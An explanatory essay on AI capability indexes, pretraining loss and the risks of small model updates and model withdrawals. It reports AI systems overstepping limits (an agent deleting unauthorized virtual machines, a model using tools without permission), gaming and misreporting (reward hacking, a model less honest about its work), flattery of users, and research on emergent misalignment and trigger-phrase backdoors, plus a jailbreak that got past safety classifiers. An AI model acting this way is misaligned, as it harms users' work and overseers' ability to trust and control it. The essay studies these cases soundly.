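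Astra's total on the Artificial Analysis index stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled out. Astra gained six points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Its hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, fell from 92% to 51%. But it did worse on a test of office work across 44 occupations, and it lost two or three points on customer support, scientific programming and reading long documents. An index with different tests or weights would have produced a different total. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) called some of the scores that earlier versions of the index gave to models like Astra "clearly silly".

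OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity and reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI slowed the release because of the model's dangers, yet the Artificial Analysis total showed no step. A capability index is useful for counting how often models improve in general, but it can miss a sharp rise in one dangerous skill.

OpenAI's version names did not track its progress on the ECI either. It made two large steps that year, and only the one in September came with a new whole version number.

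### Faster progress and larger launches

If progress is speeding up, large steps may no longer come only a few times a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the main estimate of 1.9. Varying the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

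Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Training too closely to the benchmarks could have inflated the estimate, as could Anthropic's slow progress in earlier years. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the judgement.

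Google DeepMind reported no such change. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index was rising at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

These reports can be reconciled if each company speeds up at a different time. The best ECI score from any company grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, that OpenAI accounted for most of this acceleration and was then far enough ahead to set the industry's trend. Anthropic's scores showed no similar change until late 2025, when they too began to rise about twice as fast.

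On that reading, each company went through one doubling, probably for the same reason. Around 2024 OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) to produce reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. METR instead estimates that AI help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, though it says it has no decisive evidence. The difference matters for future progress because a company can adopt large-scale RL only once, while help from AI could keep growing as the models improve.

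dprkay suggests that part of the acceleration was a single jump. Anthropic added a larger model family, Mythos, above its earlier top family, Opus. After refitting METR's data with a jump at the arrival of Mythos, dprkay found that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.63. METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump, and dprkay accepts that the rate probably changed as well. With so few models and such wide error bars, the data can't settle how much of the gain belonged to one launch.

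Progress can speed up through larger gains per launch, without more launches. dprkay uses a current trend of 29 points a year on the AECI, which implies about 15 points a year before a 1.9-fold acceleration. A company launching four major models a year would have gained just under four points per launch at the old rate, and would gain just over seven now. It would need seven or eight launches a year to keep each gain as small as before.

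One developer therefore still takes a large step a few times a year, at least on the 2026 data, but the amount of change in each step is no longer fixed. If the pace of change doubles and the launch schedule stays the same, staff have the same number of months to prepare for a jump twice as large.

### What pretraining loss measures

If every large step required a new pretraining run, as people often assume, counting new base models would be enough to count the steps, and nobody would need to argue about indexes and thresholds. Companies rarely say which base model a product uses, but in late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published a measure of how good their base models had become.

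The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To compute the loss, researchers take text that the model has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

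Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.05, the negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.07. If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 and the other words the same probabilities as before, the loss falls to 1.61.

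Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is 7.9 for the first model and 5.0 for the second. The second model is therefore as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among five equally likely tokens. A better predictor can also compress the same text further. A suitable code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so the first model would need about 3.0 bits per token and the second about 2.3.

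In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats the ability to compress text as the main source of intelligence in modern AI, and most other methods as ways of harnessing what pretraining has already produced. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it use it.

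### OpenAI's flat years and sudden fall

Pachocki published the losses of the base models behind 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the losses changed little for most of the period. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but its base model was hardly better at predicting the text. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was about as low as that of the much later GPT-5.5.

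Pretraining loss began to fall faster with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

These numbers look small because they are averages over single tokens. A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. These gains multiply over a passage of 100 tokens, so the model would give the correct passage about nine times its earlier probability after a year at the slower rate, and about six million times after a year at the faster rate. On the fitted lines, OpenAI's base models improved more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the previous three years.

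Large capability steps can come from post-training as well as from better base models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI moved from chatbots that answered at once to models that could work through hard problems at length. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

### A large step on the same base

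The clearest comparison in OpenAI's data is between GPT-4o, from May 2024, and o3, from April 2025. Lorica notes that their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. The gain is several times larger than any single step among the 2026 models on Epoch AI's list.

The 22 points came in more than one step, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, between GPT-4o and o3. A similar loss also doesn't prove that GPT-4o and o3 used the same base model. OpenAI keeps secret which models were built from which. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that most of them are modifications of one another, built on a few base models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. Even if o3 had a different base, that base was no better at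 predicting text.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a cleaner example, because it published both its model and its method. The first version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, describes how the company trained its existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with RL alone, without any worked examples from people. DeepSeek tested the result on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it.

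For each training problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and DeepSeek's software scored each one against the group's average. Suppose two answers out of eight are right, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6, so training makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Nobody told the model to write more, but its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training.

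During training, the share of AIME problems that DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved on a single try rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the trained model's score to 86.7%. The finished product, R1, also learned from written examples and scored 79.8% on a single try. DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot, built on the same base model and released less than four weeks before R1, scored 39.2%.

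A mathematics competition is a narrow test, so a gain of this size there doesn't imply an equal gain everywhere. RL tends to help most on tasks where a computer can score the attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found one that had not sped up, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. A large step from RL can therefore be very uneven across skills, and a company that tests only the skills it trained may misjudge how much the model has changed.

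R1-Zero's large gain from RL still depended partly on an already strong base model. When DeepSeek applied large-scale RL to a much smaller base model, Qwen-32B, the model reached only 47.0% on the same competition. It reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers written by R1. These results agree with Pachocki's view that later training harnesses what pretraining has built.

Anthropic has described the same pattern in its own models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect anything a model learns later through RL. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish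 news article, reports that Kaplan concluded large-scale RL greatly improved results on measures such as the ECI but barely changed loss.

### How far to trust the loss curves

The flat part of OpenAI's curve may partly reflect how the company divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz says the figures might not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that does the dividing, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it can often cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens.

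A change of tokenizer matters because the loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If the first model's tokenizer splits the page into 250 tokens, its average loss is 1.2. If the second's splits it into 200, its average is 1.5, so it looks worse even though it predicts the page just as well. If the losses weren't corrected for this, a new tokenizer could have hidden some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain why GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again between them.

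The test text is another weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggests the curve's shape could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Using the same text for every model helps, since an oddity in the text will affect all of them to some extent. But all the text comes from OpenAI's codebase. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers adjust, and a base model that had seen more code would probably predict this text better without improving equally at law or biology.

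Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss fell between four and ten times as fast after early 2026 as before, depending on how METR drew the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its base models had kept improving in the years when OpenAI's hardly did. The two companies used different texts, so nobody can compare the levels of their curves directly.

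Even if the fall was real, it may not continue at the same speed. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. METR's two lines meet close to that date. gw estimates that the base model behind GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which leaves enough time for another very large training run of three or four months.

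gw presents this as the default explanation that others need to beat, and admits that it may be wrong. If it is right, extending the line of 0.156 a year into the future would be a mistake, because OpenAI can't use up the same backlog twice. It would also make pretraining look less like a smooth process. Researchers may have made steady progress on many small problems, but the benefits reached OpenAI's products together, in one new base model.

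### Why the indexes did not jump with the loss

If base models had suddenly begun to improve several times faster, we might expect the capability indexes to have sped up too. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. The table above fits that finding. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by seven points in the six months after 5 March 2026, or about 14 points a year. Scores rose faster between GPT-4o and o3, by 22 points in 11 months, even though loss barely changed.

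The comparison is loose because a point at the top of the scale may represent a different amount of progress than a point lower down. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress in pretraining and progress in capability are nearly the same thing.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December. Models differ in how well their base model predicts text and in how much they gain from writing out more reasoning before they answer. Both indexes let models reason at length. A company can therefore raise its scores by training a model to make better use of long reasoning, even if the base model stays the same. If it improves the base model but makes less progress on the use of long reasoning, scores may rise at about their usual pace. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes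 less thoroughly than its reports.

Artificial Analysis's tests of GPT-6 Astra give the idea some support. Astra scored only two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding index but used a third as many tokens, which is roughly what one would expect if it gets more out of each token. However, OpenAI credits Astra to pretraining, RL and alignment work together and does not say how much each contributed.

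New pretraining runs and large capability steps therefore don't always coincide. OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1 were large steps without a better base, so someone who watched only for new base models would have missed them. Kaplan raises a similar objection to Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a basis for common limits on AI development, because loss doesn't reflect much of what makes models capable. A clear fall in loss also need not bring an unusual jump in overall capability.

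Pretraining still affects how large later steps can be. A developer may release a product on a new base model with modest results and then, after more RL, release a much stronger one on the same base. DeepSeek did this in less than four weeks, so the interval between large steps can be shorter than the months a pretraining run takes.

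## Whether small updates carry only small risks

A developer may take only a few large steps a year and make many smaller updates in between. Launches carry most of the risk only if those updates are fairly harmless. The earlier figure of 1 in 100,000 per update was invented, so companies' own accounts of updates that went wrong are better evidence. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all published some, and none of the changes they describe was meant as a large step in capability.

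### A flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. But the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

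Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results. A small trial group can help reveal faults that annoy its members, but flattery doesn't annoy them, at least at first.

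The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI's staff could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

### Grok in May and July

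xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounts, a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics.

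Users noticed the change to Grok's prompt at once because Grok posts its replies in public. xAI reversed the change and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Good tests would not have helped much if an employee could skip the review. xAI promised further checks and put its prompts online, but The Decoder (2025) points out that the company had explained a February incident the same way.

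The July failure had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into Grok and brought back a set of old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the instructions changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok began to echo extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies. The company then removed the old code and restructured the system around it.

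xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is true in the sense that nobody had retrained the model. But the instructions had this effect only because the model could already produce such text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Language models first learn from unfiltered text from the internet, and they do not precisely understand their system prompts, so Hall wasn't surprised that a changed prompt had brought out toxic content.

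### Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

The best-documented case from 2026 did less harm but took much longer to resolve. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits programs.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high it sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium had given slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company changed the default back.

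The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued working but had less and less of a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug when engineers tried to reproduce it, and the engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

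The third change, made on 16 April, added two sentences to the system prompt that limited how many words Claude could write between steps and in its final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the two sentences on 20 April.

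Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the reports looked like the usual complaints that a model is getting worse. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation. Fortune (2026) reports that the company rejected the accusation that it had not been open with users about the problems.

### How a small change tips a model's behaviour

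The size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect because even a few changed words or settings apply to every conversation. The network has also learned a huge range of possible behaviour, and a small change can alter which behaviour it produces.

The GPT-4o update shows how this can happen in training. Take a user who wants to quit a job on impulse, and two possible answers, one frank and one flattering. With invented numbers, the main reward signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, then

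frank answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The frank and flattering answers score equally when w is one third. When w is 25%, the frank answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.675. If engineers separately test two changes that each raise w to 30%, the frank answer stays ahead both times, by 0.71 to 0.69. Putting both changes in one update raises w to 35%, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.705 to 0.695. Training then pushes the model towards flattery wherever the scores are this close. In practice, different conversations would switch at different values of w, so the shift would be more gradual.

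Anthropic's two sentences also did their damage in combination with other prompt changes. Testing each change alone can miss this kind of problem, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten optional changes make 1,024 possible versions. A company can test just the version it plans to release, as OpenAI did, but it will find only the faults it has tests for.

### Narrow training that spreads

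Experiments on emergent misalignment provide the most striking evidence that a narrow change can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers.

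About 20% of the answers were misaligned. The model gave dangerous advice, for example, or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, about 6% of the answers were misaligned. The effect was weaker in other models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 5% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini almost never did.

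Betley and colleagues used several control conditions to find out what caused this. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class, which suggests that the effect depended on the bad intent implied by the original examples. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so readily but seldom gave misaligned answers to the open questions. The effect was also much weaker with only 500 distinct examples, repeated to keep the total amount of training the same.

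Such a fault can also be hard to find. A model trained to write insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present. Tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice and similar material and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They also produced the effect with an even smaller change than in earlier work. It was a single rank-one adjustment, about the simplest change one can make to one of a network's weight matrices.

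Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they reported that a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters became stronger in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening the pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. On this account, the insecure code makes the model more likely to act like a kind of character it had already learned about in pretraining, rather than teaching it new values. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

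Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add evidence that the starting model matters. They used the network's activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly avoided the broad misalignment while teaching the narrow task equally well.

No company would knowingly train a product on sabotaged code, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar result in more realistic conditions. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users.

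The repair was less reassuring than OpenAI's. Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A company that checked the repaired model only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was gone. Other remedies worked. One was a prompt during training that told the model cheating was acceptable there, which stopped the cheating from leading to worse behaviour.

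These experiments show that a small amount of training can change a model broadly. They didn't measure how often ordinary updates do so. Also, a model that gives alarming answers to one question in five should be easy to catch if anyone asks the right questions.

### Updates that add up

A series of updates can also change a model greatly even if no single update does. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, six weeks after GPT-5.4. Goldman (2026) described the leading models as evolving through "continuous, incremental updates" in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*.

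Small increases in a rare fault can go unnoticed and add up to a large one. If an AI agent takes a serious action without permission in 1 task out of 10,000, a company that tests every update on 20,000 tasks should expect two such actions per test. An update that makes them 10% more common raises the expected number to 2.2, a difference too small for the test to detect. After 20 updates like that, the rate is 1.1 to the power of 20, or about 6.7 times what it was, and the company should expect about 13 such actions per test. An engineer who compares the newest version with the first will notice the increase, but one who compares each version only with the previous one probably won't, because every difference looks like noise. NASA's reviewers made this mistake with the shuttle's O-rings when they judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted.

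OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after that launch, which OpenAI noticed but did not find especially alarming. The habit grew again in GPT-5.4, and this time the company traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

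The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. OpenAI applied the reward only when using the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to answers without it. Engineers then reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had an even stronger tendency to mention goblins than GPT-5.4. Reversing the original change was no longer enough because the habit had passed into GPT-5.5's training data, so OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction against it to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool.

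Goblins were also a very easy fault to trace, because anyone can search for the word. A growing tendency to mislead users about unfinished work would be harder to trace, because no keyword identifies it.

### How fast people noticed

Defenders of frequent updating can fairly answer that these are the failures we should expect if updates mostly carry small risks. Users or staff noticed the faults, the companies reversed most of them quickly, and none is known to have caused a catastrophe. In another example, from August 2025, an upgrade to the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, and Anthropic rolled it back (Willison, 2025).

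| Faulty change | How long it was in use | What people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | A few hours | Unprompted claims about South Africa |
| Code feeding into Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | Praise of Hitler |
| Claude's serving software, August 2025 | 56.5 hours | Poorer or malformed answers |
| Claude Code's word limits, April 2026 | 4 days | Worse code |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 5 days | Flattery |
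| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | Forgetfulness |
| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | 34 days | Less intelligent work |
| OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy style | At least 4 months | Goblins |

In five of the eight cases, the fault did last only "hours or days". How long a fault lasted seems to depend mainly on how conspicuous it was. The most offensive behaviour lasted less than a day, while faults that resembled ordinary bad answers lasted for weeks. There is no reason to expect the most dangerous faults to be the most conspicuous. Someone who receives subtly insecure code, for example, may not find out for months.

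The list also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, because a company can't write a post-mortem about them. The record is therefore evidence that companies can fix the faults they know about, but much weaker evidence that they find the serious ones quickly.

Restoring the old GPT-4o also could not undo what the flattering version had told people, and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Still, these harms are limited, and it is hard to think of a plausible version of most changes in the table that would have killed many people.

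### A small change to a very capable model

The main weakness of the reply is that the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Size affects how likely engineers are to be surprised, but how bad a surprise can be depends more on what the model can do and what it has access to. If Grok could have acted on its extremist replies instead of just posting them, the same few lines of old instructions would have been far more dangerous.

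The Decoder describes an incident that OpenAI documented with GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorized it to delete three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When Sol could not find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly deleted working copies of code. It stopped only when the user objected. OpenAI linked the behaviour to certain configurations of the system prompt, which an engineer can edit in minutes, so a small edit may affect whether an agent destroys someone's work.

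Even a very rare fault of this kind will occur often if an agent does enough tasks. An agent that does a million tasks a day and wrongly deletes a file in 1 task out of 100,000 will delete 40 files in four days, and rolling back the update won't restore them. In a chatbot without file access, the same fault would produce 40 strange sentences.

Small updates are even riskier when they affect safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use because GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Some of those protections are filters and settings, which belong to the layers that are quickest to change. A tiny edit that accidentally switched one off would add nothing to the model's abilities, but it could give the public abilities that OpenAI had meant to hold back, and attackers might need only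 a few hours to exploit them. The May incident at xAI shows that such an edit can get around review, although a company with a more dangerous model would presumably guard its settings better.

Even one clear case in which a company made a seemingly routine change to an already very capable model, and severe harm followed before anyone could reverse it, would count heavily against the reply. So would a dangerous fault that built up over many updates and came to light only after a year. The published post-mortems include neither. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* comes closer. It describes agents that misbehaved during evaluations partly because of minor operational mistakes, but these incidents did not involve updates to a deployed model.

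The closest thing to a test so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but also less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. An agent that gives up less easily may also stop less often to ask permission.

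*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help, though the version number suggests a small change. The case therefore shows that a new version of a very capable model can become more useful and less trustworthy at the same time, but not that a minor update to Astra would be dangerous.

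The cancellation also supports the defenders of updating, because OpenAI found the problem before any customer did. After the GPT-4o episode, the company promised to let concerns about deception and similar behaviour block a release even when other measures looked good, and it apparently kept that promise here. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects to leaving it to a private company. OpenAI also knew to test for the two faults, whereas in April 2025 it had no test for the fault that mattered.

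## Whether a new generation can be withdrawn after release

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra cleanly because no customer was using it yet. Withdrawing a model is harder when a company finds a serious fault after launch. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs only on computers the company controls, the company can cut off access by refusing requests. It can also restore the previous model, provided it has kept that model running and the old model doesn't share the fault. But neither step undoes what people have already done with the new model, such as breaking into a computer network or building a business process around it. People who point out that companies can roll AI back usually mean cutting off access or restoring the old model, and even these steps have proved less simple than they sound.

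### Three days of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had offered the public before. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software. Anthropic warned in its launch post that without safeguards people could use the model's hacking skills to cause serious damage. Fable 5 therefore came with new safety filters called classifiers. When they detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

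The government knew about the launch in advance and did not object, according to a source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

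The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It used export controls to bar every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Opus 4.8 and the other older models kept working.

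Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the weakness was narrow and other models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Export lawyers also doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to issue the order, because customers use a hosted model remotely and nobody exports it.

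Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason for acting when he wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. An official argued in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model should stay locked until the government had hardened its own security systems. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. But he confirmed that it had not gone through an interagency review.

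The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. This is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, but much weaker evidence about the next one. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, and testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one before the launch. The government may therefore have acted on weak evidence while having a reasonable worry about the model.

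On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic promised in return for the lifting of the controls to find and deal with security problems itself, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

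### Who decided, who paid and what changed

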